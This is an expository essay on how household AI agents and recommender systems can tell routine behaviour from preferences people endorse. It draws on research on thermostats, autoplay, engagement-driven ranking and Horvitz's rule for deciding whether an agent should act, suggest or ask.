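| She spends the evening in an equally cool study | The sofa is absent | She leaves the heating alone | She turns it up | She may be wearing a thicker jumper |
| On a day off, she sits on the sofa at three in the afternoon | The sofa is present, but not the usual hour | She turns the dial even if the room is warm | She turns it only if she is cold | The hour may be part of the cue |

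A holiday away from home removes all of Mara's usual cues at once, but her thermostat has no record of whether she turns up the heating in a rented cottage.

On warm evenings, Mara's first turn of the heating dial matters most in testing for habit. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) note in *Hierarchical Action Control* that even heavily trained animals quickly change their behaviour once the action produces the unwanted result. If Mara turns up the heating in a warm room and turns it down 20 minutes later, the second turn shows that she is too hot, but the first is still evidence of habit. She may also pause before touching the dial the next time, so later warm evenings that week may be weaker tests.

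### Does persistence prove habit?

An action that stops when its result loses value was probably goal-directed. Researchers disagree much more about what it means when the action continues.

Researchers in one well-known study gave cinema-goers stale popcorn. People who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it, while those who seldom did stopped. The usual conclusion is that the first group ate out of habit. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, suggests that regular popcorn eaters may instead feel a film is incomplete without popcorn, in which case stale popcorn would still serve their aim. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* similarly lists the smell, the sound of chewing and the pleasure of passing the time among the reasons someone might eat popcorn, and spoiling one of these leaves the others intact.

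Mara could also have several reasons for turning up the heating. Even on an evening when the oven has warmed the room, she might turn it up because Joel is about to come in from the cold, or because a warm radiator is part of settling down for the night.

An old movement can also persist as part of a larger goal. *Associations do not energize behavior* (Eder and Dignath, 2021) discusses a thought experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin about a door whose handle works in reverse. Lewin expected that someone who knew this would lift the handle without difficulty when asked to open the door, but would probably push it down as usual if their aim was to get into the next room. On Lewin's view, the wish to enter the room drives the familiar movement, and the handle alone would not trigger it. In a related experiment, participants learned to avoid a shock by pressing a finger down, and most of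 them immediately lifted the finger instead when the experimenter reversed the position of their arm.

Balleine and Dezfouli object on statistical grounds to calling an action a habit because changing its result made no difference. This treats the absence of an effect as a finding, when the actor might be confused or forgetful. De Houwer adds that the change may have been too small to matter, or the experiment too small to detect its effect. For example, if the oven warmed the room by only half a degree, that would be a very weak test of Mara's motives.

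Removing the cue has a different weakness. De Houwer accepts that if an action happens only when a cue is present, the cue probably helps cause it. But the action may still serve a goal, since people want different things in different places. If the sofa stands by a cold window, Mara may want more heat there than in the study.

The tests are still useful despite these objections. De Houwer warns against insisting that there is always a hidden goal, and says researchers should accept that a behaviour is habitual if further studies fail to support the alternative. For an agent, this means checking whether specific rival explanations, such as Joel's arrival or the cold window, account for an action's persistence before treating that persistence as strong evidence of a cue.

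### Sofa evenings and study evenings

A numerical example shows the value of a changed situation. Suppose the agent thinks Mara turns the dial either because she wants to be warmer or because the sofa triggers the action. It starts with a probability of 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for the sofa cue. These and all following figures are invented.

On a sofa evening, both explanations predict a dial turn with probability 0.9. After thirty such evenings, each with a turn, the probability that she acts for warmth is

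(0.7 × 0.9³⁰) / (0.7 × 0.9³⁰ + 0.3 × 0.9³⁰) = 0.7

The agent has learned nothing about which explanation is right, although it can now predict the next sofa evening with confidence.

Now suppose Mara spends some evenings in the study, which is equally cool and where she can raise the heating just as easily. If she acts for warmth, the probability that she leaves the heating alone is 0.2. If the sofa drives her, it is 0.8. After three study evenings without a turn, the probability of warmth is

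(0.7 × 0.2³) / (0.7 × 0.2³ + 0.3 × 0.8³) = 0.0056 / 0.1592 ≈ 0.035

It falls to about 0.37 after the first evening and 0.13 after the second. Three evenings in another room provided evidence about whether the action was habit or choice that thirty evenings on the sofa could not.

The calculation assumes that the evenings are independent once we know which explanation is true. That would be wrong if Mara had a fever all week, or had left a thick blanket on the study chair. If one cause explains all three evenings, they count as a single observation and the probability of warmth is 0.37. The result also depends on how much the probability of no turn differs between the explanations. If those probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the probability of warmth after three quiet evenings would be about 0.41.

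Leaving out an explanation can do as much damage. Suppose that 0.2 of the original 0.7 goes to the possibility that Mara turns up the heating for Joel, who never sits in the study. Like the cue explanation, this one predicts with probability 0.8 that she won't turn it up there. After three quiet evenings, the probability that she acts for her own warmth falls to about 0.015, but the probability that she responds to the cue rises only to 0.59, and the probability that she acts for Joel's comfort is 0.39. More evenings in the study would never help the agent distinguish the last two explanations, because they predict the same behavior there. The agent would need to see what she does on the sofa when Joel is out.

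If Mara turned up the heating in the study, the probability that warmth is the explanation should rise by less than the increase from 0.7 to 0.9 that the original two explanations and figures give. Bouton found that a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control, so Mara might decide afresh in the study that she is cold and still turn the dial automatically on the sofa.

The 0.2 and 0.8 also reflect the agent's assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who may want to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. We could find out which by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but only because we already assume a good deal about how people pursue such aims. Without similar assumptions, an agent could explain everything Mara does by supposing that she values turning dials when she is on sofas. Rawat and Rust cite a proof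 that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, but the proof assumes that the person acts rationally, which is what is in doubt here.

Even a reliable answer would show only whether the dial turn is cue-driven or goal-directed, not whether Mara endorses it. To learn that, the agent would probably have to ask her.

### An agent that should not mistake routine for preference

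*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop computer assistant that tries to distinguish what people do repeatedly from what they prefer. A language model examines screenshots and the user's keystrokes and clicks, writes a short description of what the person is doing and what they are probably trying to achieve, and decides whether to offer help. Coco then learns from the response, counting the decision as correct if the person accepts the offer and as a mistake if they dismiss it.

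Over time, Coco builds a list of rules about when its user wants help. A final prompt has the model condense these rules into a summary of the user's intentions and preferences, with the instruction "Do not treat a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference." This is sensible, since someone may open the same spreadsheet every morning only because their job requires it.

Other parts of the system work against that caution. Coco searches its records for times when it should have offered help but didn't, and it uses repeated work as one sign of them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are potential opportunities, not confirmed preferences. The prompt for this search also forbids inferring a preference "merely from silence", yet Coco counts an offer as rejected if the user ignores it until it disappears.

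Shao and colleagues tested the system on recordings of computer work, using another AI model to simulate four kinds of user and decide when each would want help. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its offers that were welcome with the share of needs it noticed. Three underlying models scored 0.12–0.19 without adaptation and 0.35–0.48 with the better of two adaptation methods. With the best-scoring model and method, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for a simulated user who liked to delegate whole tasks, but it stayed at 0.39 for one who preferred to learn by doing. The rate of false alarms rose from about 5% to 25%, mostly because the unadapted model hardly ever offered help.

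Ten people then used Coco for a week, and their average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of them received no suggestion they found helpful. The study had no comparison group without adaptation, so some of the improvement may have come from people learning how to use Coco. The score also didn't count occasions when someone wanted help but didn't ask for it.

One of the researchers used Coco for a week and examined what it had learned. By the second day, it was following a crude rule that a visible "TODO" in a document was a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help only when the researcher was filling in the gap, not when they were scrolling through the document. As with Mara's study, seeing the same person in a different situation was more useful than seeing another repetition.

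The experiments didn't test the instruction about recurrence separately, so its effect is unclear. The scores measure whether people welcomed an offer at the time, not whether they endorsed what they were doing. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation could reinforce undesirable patterns or fit too closely to temporary behaviour. A thermostat that learned this way might offer to raise the heating at nine every evening and get a yes from Mara each time, even if the sofa was the only reason she accepted.

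## Learning from what people watch and play

Coco made offers that people could accept or dismiss. A media player rarely gets such a clear answer, so it has to learn from what someone starts, skips and leaves running. According to *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on social media feeds, most platforms train software to predict how likely a person is to click on, watch or comment on each item, and rank items mainly by those predictions.

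A simple video player might rank shows by multiplying the probability that someone will start one by the number of minutes they will probably watch. Suppose Joel has a 50% chance of starting a quiz show and would watch for 60 minutes, for a score of 30. A documentary with a 40% chance and 50 minutes scores 20, so the player lists the quiz show first. But if half of the quiz show's minutes come from episodes that started automatically, and the player counts only the minutes Joel chose, the quiz show's score drops to 15 and the documentary goes first.

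Companies often judge a new ranking by the same kind of data. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, using records of what the service recommended and what people played. Such records can show that a new ranking changed what people watched, but not whether they were glad of the change.

### What autoplay adds to the record

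Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds of inactivity unless the subscriber has turned autoplay off. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effect of turning it off. Half of 76 regular US viewers did so for 10–17 days while the other half kept it on, and the researchers compared both groups with their own previous six months.

Turning autoplay off shortened sessions by about 17 minutes and reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day, a large effect for people who had been watching about 50 minutes a day. Both groups watched more than before, perhaps because they knew they were in a study about Netflix, so the 21 minutes is the difference between two increases. The gap between episodes grew by only 24 seconds, but that was apparently long enough for some people to stop.

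If people watch that much less when they have to press a button, an episode that starts automatically is weak evidence that anyone wanted to watch it. The log also doesn't record whether anyone was awake, and several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep. The study was small and short, and it excluded anyone who had previously turned autoplay off, so it probably missed the people who dislike autoplay most.

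### When longer sessions make people worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a media platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away. In their mathematical model, the platform, like the host, aims only to please, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from chasing profit.

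The model divides a viewer into an impulsive system and a reflective one, and treats the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones. Applied to a series, it works like this:

1. The reflective system decides whether to open the player, based on what it expects the whole session to be worth.
2. While the person still wants to watch, each episode is worth *v* on average. Every episode also costs *W*, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.
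3. After each episode, the reflective system wants another with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and any further episodes are worth nothing to it.
4. After each episode, the impulsive system is hooked with probability *p*, and the person watches the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective system can end the session only when the impulsive system isn't hooked.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". The averages are then:

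session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the episodes the person wanted and the second covers the ones that followed. If expected welfare is negative, the reflective system never opens the player.

The table uses invented values, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1 throughout.

| Series | q | p | Average episodes per session | Welfare |
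|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull to continue | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Some pull | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Strong pull | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Strongest pull the viewer will accept | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Lasting interest, no pull | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A platform that increased only moreishness would see sessions lengthen from two episodes to six, and might conclude that viewers were increasingly happy. Just past *p* = 0.8, viewers would quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the viewer with zero welfare. The third and fifth rows have the same average session length, but welfare is ten times higher in the fifth.

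Their central theorem is that, in general, if the content that maximises viewing differs from the content that would be best for the viewer, the first is more moreish, or it holds the reflective system's interest for longer while being worth less per episode, or both. A long course of instructional videos would fit the second description if one short video would have been enough.

A moreish series may also be a better one, and up to a point viewing and welfare can rise together. Maximising viewing also does little harm if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. But a platform can't tell from session lengths alone which situation it is in.

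Kleinberg and colleagues assume that opening the player is always a reflective decision. This is their model's weakest assumption for a home, because someone who switches on the television whenever they sit down on the sofa may be doing so out of habit. The model also leaves out that past viewing can increase the desire to watch more.

### Teaching the player by refusing

A viewer who understands this could try to train the player. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when that would work. In this model, a person's reflective system decides whether to accept each recommendation, and their impulsive system decides how long they stay with it. The software has information about how people of each kind behave, and recommends whatever will keep them engaged longest.

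In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose this is Ines doing her homework. She listens to ten songs on average when she accepts the singer and five when she accepts calm music. For recommending the singer to lead to less listening on average than recommending calm music, she must accept the singer less than half the time (5/10). But each time she refuses, she misses music she enjoys.

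If enough other listeners share her aim, the software will start with calm music as long as she would refuse the singer often enough. If they are rare, it starts with the singer, and she has to give up some enjoyable listening before the recommendations change. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

number of recommendations ahead > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

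If calm music is worth 10 to Ines and the singer 8, she must plan more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, she must plan more than 10 ahead. If Ines were less patient, she would accept the singer every time, and her record would look like a contented fan's.

Shirali then adds a button that only signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. If pressing it takes Ines 1 unit of effort, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. She can use the button to show the software what she wants, so she no longer has to refuse the singer completely. If pressing it took 4 units, the advantage would disappear.

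These results are mathematical and assume that Ines knows exactly what each kind of music is worth to her. Still, people do restrict their behaviour to control what a device learns, like the man who limited himself to three thermostat adjustments a day. Pressing a button labelled "not while I'm working" would be much easier for them.

### How much use do people regret?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured the gap between what people do and what they would have chosen in advance. They recruited American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and recorded their screen time with an app. The analysis covers 1,933 people's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube, which together averaged 153 minutes a day per person at the start.

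The experiment had two separately randomised parts. In the first, a quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During that time, they used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group. After the payments stopped, the difference was 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three after that. Allcott and colleagues take this persistence as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using the apps today increases the desire to use them later.

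In the second part, 60% of participants could set their own daily time limits. They weren't paid to do so, but 78% of them still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks. Access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and people gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Paying to restrict your use is stronger evidence that you want to cut down than saying so in a survey.

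Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes because use is habit-forming, so giving in today makes it harder to resist tomorrow. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The volunteers weren't representative of American adults, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased the effect.

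Self-control problems vary widely between people, so a home player shouldn't discount everyone's viewing by 31%. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that these problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The type of media matters too. In the original survey, video streaming was among the things people most wanted to cut back on, while they wanted slightly more music and podcasts.

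### Ranking by what people say they value

Some platforms now ask viewers whether they are satisfied with what they watch. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day randomised test in two parts of a short-video platform. The control group saw videos ranked by the existing system. For the other group, the researchers adjusted the system to favour videos it predicted would satisfy people, based on questionnaire replies. Because few people answer questionnaires, the system had to generalise from a small number of replies.

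Reported satisfaction improved, and so did watch time, time in the app, likes, comments and a measure of how often people returned over seven days. So on that platform, asking people what they valued didn't reduce viewing. But a week is too short to show whether they stayed satisfied, and watching more may not benefit people who already watched too much.

A follow-up, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), treats the satisfaction data as biased and tries to correct the bias. Adding the correction to the questionnaire-based system improved results again over seven days. The researchers conclude that the system now better reflects "true user satisfaction", but they measured success by retention, viewing, likes and similar behavior rather than by what people said.

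People can also spend less time on videos that match their stated interests. *CLEAR* (2026) compares Instagram Reels recommendations that matched an interest the viewer had stated with other recommendations to the same group of viewers. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others, but they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and were slightly more likely to skip them within three seconds. Ranking by viewing time instead of likes would therefore move the matching videos down. The comparison wasn't randomised, so people may have spent less time on the matching videos because those videos were shorter.

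A recommender system can learn from how people respond even to a video that asks them to stop watching. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report a randomised experiment in which a video platform promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The clips were more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks afterwards.

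Luo and colleagues trace this to the recommender system. It had shown some people few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of how they would respond. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system then recommended more related videos. They describe this as correcting a mistaken estimate of people's true preferences. That may be right about people's taste in celebrities, but it doesn't mean they wanted to be awake at three in the morning. A home player that suggests going to bed should keep the person's response to the suggestion out of the data it uses for ranking.

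### Why stated preferences can mislead too

People may describe the viewer they would like to be, or the one they think others would respect. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide coins among the kinds of content they wanted to see. The study recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. That person may have given in to temptation, or may have been embarrassed to spend coins on gossip.

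General values are an even weaker guide to which film someone wants to watch. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a 57-item survey of personal values to order the posts in a feed. But someone who cares deeply about justice might reasonably not want to watch a courtroom drama after work.

Many people turn on the television to avoid thinking. For *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users, who often watched to manage their mood. Some of its features also led them to watch more than they had planned. A University of Chicago article about the interviews suggests that bored or exhausted people may be more willing to hand over control. If so, letting the next episode start can be part of what they wanted from the evening.

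The autoplay experiment supports this view to some extent. Beforehand, 84% of participants thought they watched a reasonable amount. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often because it was convenient, while about a third planned to leave it off. One person's reason was "I like putting things back like they were", which isn't a considered view of autoplay. Participants also made these plans without knowing how much less the group had watched, so their answers fall short of endorsed preferences, which require knowing the relevant facts.

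People can also watch too much and still get a lot out of it. In the model's second row, the viewer watches one unwanted episode on average but is still better off than without the player. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost American users about $20 billion a year, but they cite estimates that individual platforms provide benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion. A player that cut off everything that tempts people to keep watching could easily do more harm than good.

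### Signals a home player could use

Actively selecting a title is better evidence of an endorsed preference than letting one start automatically, and searching for a film by name is better evidence than picking one from a crowded screen. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that preview images can also trigger the impulsive system. If each image independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 27% on a screen with three titles and 65% on a screen with ten.

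Stopping is informative when autoplay is on, because it requires an action. But the person may only be going to bed, so stopping doesn't establish that they disliked the series. Comparing evenings with and without autoplay would help more. If Ines reliably starts the next episode of one series herself but drops another as soon as she has to press a button, autoplay probably accounted for more of her viewing of the second.

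If someone resumes a series the next day, that suggests they found it worth watching, since the previous evening's impulse has passed. But the money experiment showed that past use can itself increase later use, and sitting down on the sofa may be what prompts them to start watching. Resuming at an unusual time or in another room is stronger evidence that they value the series, though on a shared screen the player must also identify who returned.

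A rating given the next morning comes closest to what the person thinks on reflection. Such ratings will always be scarce, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out when viewing time can be trusted. Their model predicts different patterns for the two series in the table that both average five episodes per session. For the series with lasting interest, every extra episode adds 2 units of welfare. For the one with a strong pull, sessions of three episodes are worth the most, about 2.2 units on average, while sessions of ten are worth about −1.5. If Ines's morning ratings rise with session length up to three episodes and then fall, the player should stop counting the fourth episode in the series' favour.

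## Deciding whether to act, suggest or ask

Morning ratings and evenings in another room can improve an agent's estimate of what someone endorses, but the agent still has to decide what to do with an uncertain estimate. Suppose it is ten to nine, and the thermostat predicts that Mara will soon raise the heating to 22 °C. It can raise the temperature without telling her, raise it and send her a message, ask her first, or do nothing.

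If the AI changes the heating without telling the resident, it takes none of her attention, but she may not notice a mistake until the gas bill arrives. If it sends her a message about the change, she has to glance at it but can reverse the change sooner. Asking her first prevents the mistake if she answers truthfully, but it interrupts her. If the AI does nothing, she has to turn the dial herself, which takes little effort.

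### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described a way to choose among such options. He worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, an assistant that estimated, whenever someone opened an email, how likely they were to want their calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It chose the option with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up:

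expected value of acting = p × (value if the person wants the action) + (1 − p) × (value if they don't)

For a household agent, let p be the probability that the person endorses the change. The following values are invented. Doing nothing is worth 0, a change the person endorses is worth 1, a change they don't endorse costs 4, and a question costs 0.3. If people answer truthfully, the agent that asks will make only the changes they endorse, so the expected values are:

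- acting: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4
- asking: p − 0.3
- doing nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.3. Acting is better than asking when 5p − 4 is greater than p − 0.3, or p is above 0.925. If a wrong act loses only 0.5, acting is worth 1.5p − 0.5 and is better than asking when p is above 0.4.

More generally, acting beats asking when

p > 1 − (cost of a question / cost of a wrong act)

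This formula doesn't include the benefit of a correct action, because an agent that asks first gets the same benefit when the person says yes. The usefulness of a change is therefore no reason to act without asking, as long as the person will answer in time.

LookOut estimated the probability that someone wanted their calendar at that moment, and it kept learning by recording which emails people followed by opening the calendar. A household agent needs a slightly different probability, that the person endorses the action. The difference hardly mattered for LookOut, because people seldom regret opening a calendar. A thermostat that learned in the same way would estimate the probability that Mara turns the dial. Suppose that probability is 0.9, but the probability that she endorses the change is only 0.5. If a wrong act counts as a loss of 1, the threshold for acting is 0.7. The agent would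 raise the heating every evening if it used the first probability, and ask her if it used the second.

### A door lock and a lamp

At eleven one night, the front door is unlocked and the hall lamp is on. Normally the door is locked and the lamp is off by then, and the agent is 90% sure in each case that the family would endorse the usual state.

| | Cost of a wrong act | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of doing nothing |
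|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the door | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Switching off the lamp | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0 |

Even if the agent is equally confident about both, it should ask before locking the door but switch off the lamp without asking. Ines may have taken the rubbish out in her socks without her keys or phone, and locking the door would shut her out. If the agent is wrong about the lamp, someone can switch it back on. Unlocking a door is even riskier. If the harm from a wrong unlocking is set at 100, the agent would need to be 99.7% sure before unlocking without asking, and no record of a family's routine is likely to justify that much confidence.

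Leaving a door unlocked all night is risky, so locking it may be worth 3 instead of 1. Asking would then be better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1, but the threshold for locking the door without asking would still be 0.925.

Sending Joel a message can change which option is best. Suppose the message leads him to let Ines in after one minute instead of ten, which reduces the harm of a wrong locking from 4 to 1, and the demand on his attention counts as a harm of 0.05. Locking the door and sending the message is then worth 2p − 1.05. At 90% confidence this is 0.75, which is better than asking. Locking silently is best only above about 98% confidence. This depends on Joel seeing the message, and he may already be asleep.

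Horvitz also notes that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on something else. For example, changing the living room lights is more disruptive in the middle of a film. He recommends that an agent do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. A thermostat could similarly raise the temperature by one degree instead of three.

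### Untruthful answers and repeated questions

The values above assume that everyone answers and that every answer is honest. People may say yes because they are tired, or because they want the notification to go away. Suppose that happens for a quarter of the changes they don't endorse. With a wrong act costing 4, asking is then worth

p − 0.25 × 4 × (1 − p) − 0.3 = 2p − 1.3

With careless answers, asking is better than doing nothing only above 0.65, and acting becomes better than asking at 0.9. Asking was previously the best choice from 0.3 to 0.925, so careless answers shrink that range by more than half.

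People don't always answer questions. LookOut withdrew its question after a while, and waited longer if the person was more likely to want help. If people answer only half the time and the agent does nothing when it gets no answer, asking is worth 0.5p − 0.3, which is better than doing nothing only when p is above 0.6.

The calculation also treats each decision separately, so it leaves out how interruptions add up. Asking Mara about the heating on thirty evenings would add up to 30 × 0.3 = 9. One question about all thirty would count as only 0.3, and would be worth asking even if the chance of a yes were just over 1%. So it is usually better to ask about a schedule than about tonight, provided the agent remembers the answer. But a careless yes would also apply for thirty evenings, so this question deserves more care.

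Each question may also annoy people more than the last. If the penalty for asking rises from 0.3 to 0.8, asking about the door is never better than both alternatives, and the agent should lock it without asking whenever p is above 0.8. This is strange, because someone who is sick of being interrupted might want the agent to leave the door alone, but the formula makes the agent lock it more readily. For locks, a designer would do better to rule out unasked action than to rely on an estimate of someone's irritation.

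### Asking what someone would endorse

"Do you usually turn the heating up at nine?" is a poor question, because the agent already has the answer. "Shall I turn it up now?", sent when Mara has just sat down on the sofa, isn't much better, because the same cue that leads her to turn the dial may also lead her to say yes.

A better version would arrive on Saturday morning:

> On most evenings this month, the heating went from 19 to 22 °C at nine. Continuing this would use about 8% more gas than staying at 19. On ordinary evenings, would you like 19, 20, 22, or no automatic change?

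The 8% is invented, but a real agent would need an estimate, because endorsement depends on knowing the relevant facts. The estimate should also cover effects on other people, such as Joel being cold at 19 °C. Presentation matters too, because "wasting 8% more gas" would push Mara toward a lower setting, and a picture of a cosy family would push her toward a higher one.

The question should also include alternatives she might choose. If the agent offers only 22 °C or nothing, it can't learn that she would be happy with 20 °C and a blanket. "No automatic change" lets her keep the decision, and "I don't mind" would suit people who have never thought about the matter. Without that option, they may pick an answer at random, and the agent may treat it as a considered view.

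The agent shouldn't preselect an option or take silence as agreement. In the office experiment described earlier, lowering the default by one degree led people to choose lower temperatures. The order of the options can also influence what people choose, so the agent could vary it if it asks again in a later season.

If the agent asks Mara away from the sofa, say on a mild Saturday morning, she may underestimate how cold she gets at night, just as the California households may have when they programmed 64 °F. The agent could ask once in the morning and again late in the evening, after the impulse has passed but while she still remembers how the room felt. Two matching answers are much better evidence than either alone, but if they differ, the agent has no good reason to automate the change.

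Even on a suitable day, the exact moment matters. LookOut's users wanted time to read a message before accepting help with it, and more time for longer messages, so Horvitz made the software wait before offering help. Similarly, a household agent shouldn't ask about next month's heating while someone is carrying in the shopping.

### Why people misexplain their habits

The suggested question leaves out why Mara turns up the heating. People are often wrong about why they do things, as the psychologists Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood showed in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022).

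Their first study was an online experiment with 809 adults. Miller (2022), in *Wake up and smell the habit*, an article from the University of Southern California, describes the procedure:

1. Participants recalled a happy, unhappy or neutral memory.
2. They practised pressing a left-hand or right-hand key many times.
3. The researchers asked whether they would help by doing some extra trials. To answer, they pressed one of the same keys, so some people had practised "yes" or "no" more than the other.

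People who had practised the "no" key more were more likely to refuse than people who had practised both keys equally. But participants tended to attribute their decision to their mood, which influenced it much less than the practice did.

The second study followed 112 US college students who drank coffee. They said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in prompting them to drink it. Every two hours for a week, they recorded their coffee drinking and how tired they felt, and these records showed that the two influences were equally strong. Participants still gave too much weight to inner states when they were paid to be accurate and when they explained other people's behaviour. Joel's explanation of Mara's evenings might therefore be no better than her own.

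The experiment provides stronger evidence about causes, because the researchers controlled which key people practised. However, a tendency formed by pressing keys during one experiment is very different from a habit formed over years of evenings on a sofa. The coffee study looked at real habits but couldn't rule out other causes. It also found that tiredness did affect the students' coffee drinking, though less than they thought.

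People's answers are still useful. Someone who is wrong about why they drink coffee can still be right that they are glad to have it. Mara can say whether she wants to save gas, whether she liked the room at 22 °C and which settings she would refuse, although she may answer dishonestly or change her mind later. An agent can usually trust those answers more than her account of what caused her to turn the dial.

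People can also give useful information about the circumstances of a habit. *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, an exploratory study of habit questionnaires, found that participants rated commuting by public transport as tied more to places and times than to moods or other people. For snacking, mood had the highest of the comparable ratings. Given what Mazar and Wood found, that rating may be too high. Even so, if Mara says that she turns up the heating when she sits down, whatever the hour, the agent should compare evenings she spends on the sofa with evenings she spends elsewhere.

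People can still endorse a habit because they are mistaken about why they have it. If Mara wants 22 °C because she thinks she is always cold at nine, the agent could tell her that she also turned up the heating on four evenings when the room was already at 22. She could then make a better-informed decision, which might be that she doesn't need the change or that she likes the routine anyway.

### Longer conversations about values

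Some preferences are too complicated for one multiple-choice question, and people may not have formed them yet. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that helps people work out what they think while it learns their preferences. It runs as a conversation:

1. The person names a value, such as respectful behaviour.
2. The software picks a varied set of examples of an agent's behaviour, and the person says what they think of each and why.
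3. A language model guesses which features the person is judging by and suggests others they might consider.
4. The person accepts or rejects these suggestions. If their view has changed, they can go through the examples again.
5. The software finds the new example it is least sure how the person would judge, and asks about that one.

The language model then uses the whole conversation to predict how the person would judge other cases. A thermostat might describe several past evenings to Mara, guess that she cares about saving gas only when nobody else is cold, and ask whether the outdoor temperature should matter too.

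In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated character was picking apples respectfully in an orchard shared with others. The system's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68%, against 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. In the second study, nine people considered dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to choose whom to endanger. Accuracy was 65% with the conversation and 53% without. With so few people, the second gain is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

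These gains required conversations averaging about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. That is too long to spend on a hall lamp, but it might be reasonable once a year for heating, which affects comfort and bills every day. Even after these conversations, the predictions were right about two times in three, which isn't reliable enough to control a door lock. The system used GPT-3.5, an old language model, so a current one would probably do better.

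Enough simple judgements can also work well. In the car study, software trained on 30 of each person's judgements reached 79% accuracy, though this took five times as many examples as the conversation. In the orchard study, 30 judgements gave only 59%. People also disagreed more about respect than about the car, and a model trained on everyone's judgements of respect did no better than guessing. A manufacturer's average of its customers' ideas of a sensible evening may therefore be a poor substitute for asking the household.

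Several participants changed their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be, since people can't endorse an option they haven't thought of. But the suggestions may also have steered them. The researchers tested the predictions on judgements participants made after the conversation, so the system could have scored better partly because it had influenced those judgements. The system also helped when people's opinions stayed fixed, which suggests that influence wasn't the whole explanation.

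A household agent could reduce this risk by raising considerations on both sides. If it mentions gas, it should also mention Joel's comfort. It could also check a week later whether Mara still holds a view she formed during the conversation.

### Permission settings in current products

Some household products let people choose how much the software does without asking. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes three settings for the feature that learns from people's temperature adjustments. Amazon's Alexa has a similar feature, Hunches, which guesses from how people use their devices. Suggestions are on by default (Amazon, *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*), but people have to set up automatic actions separately (Amazon, *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*).

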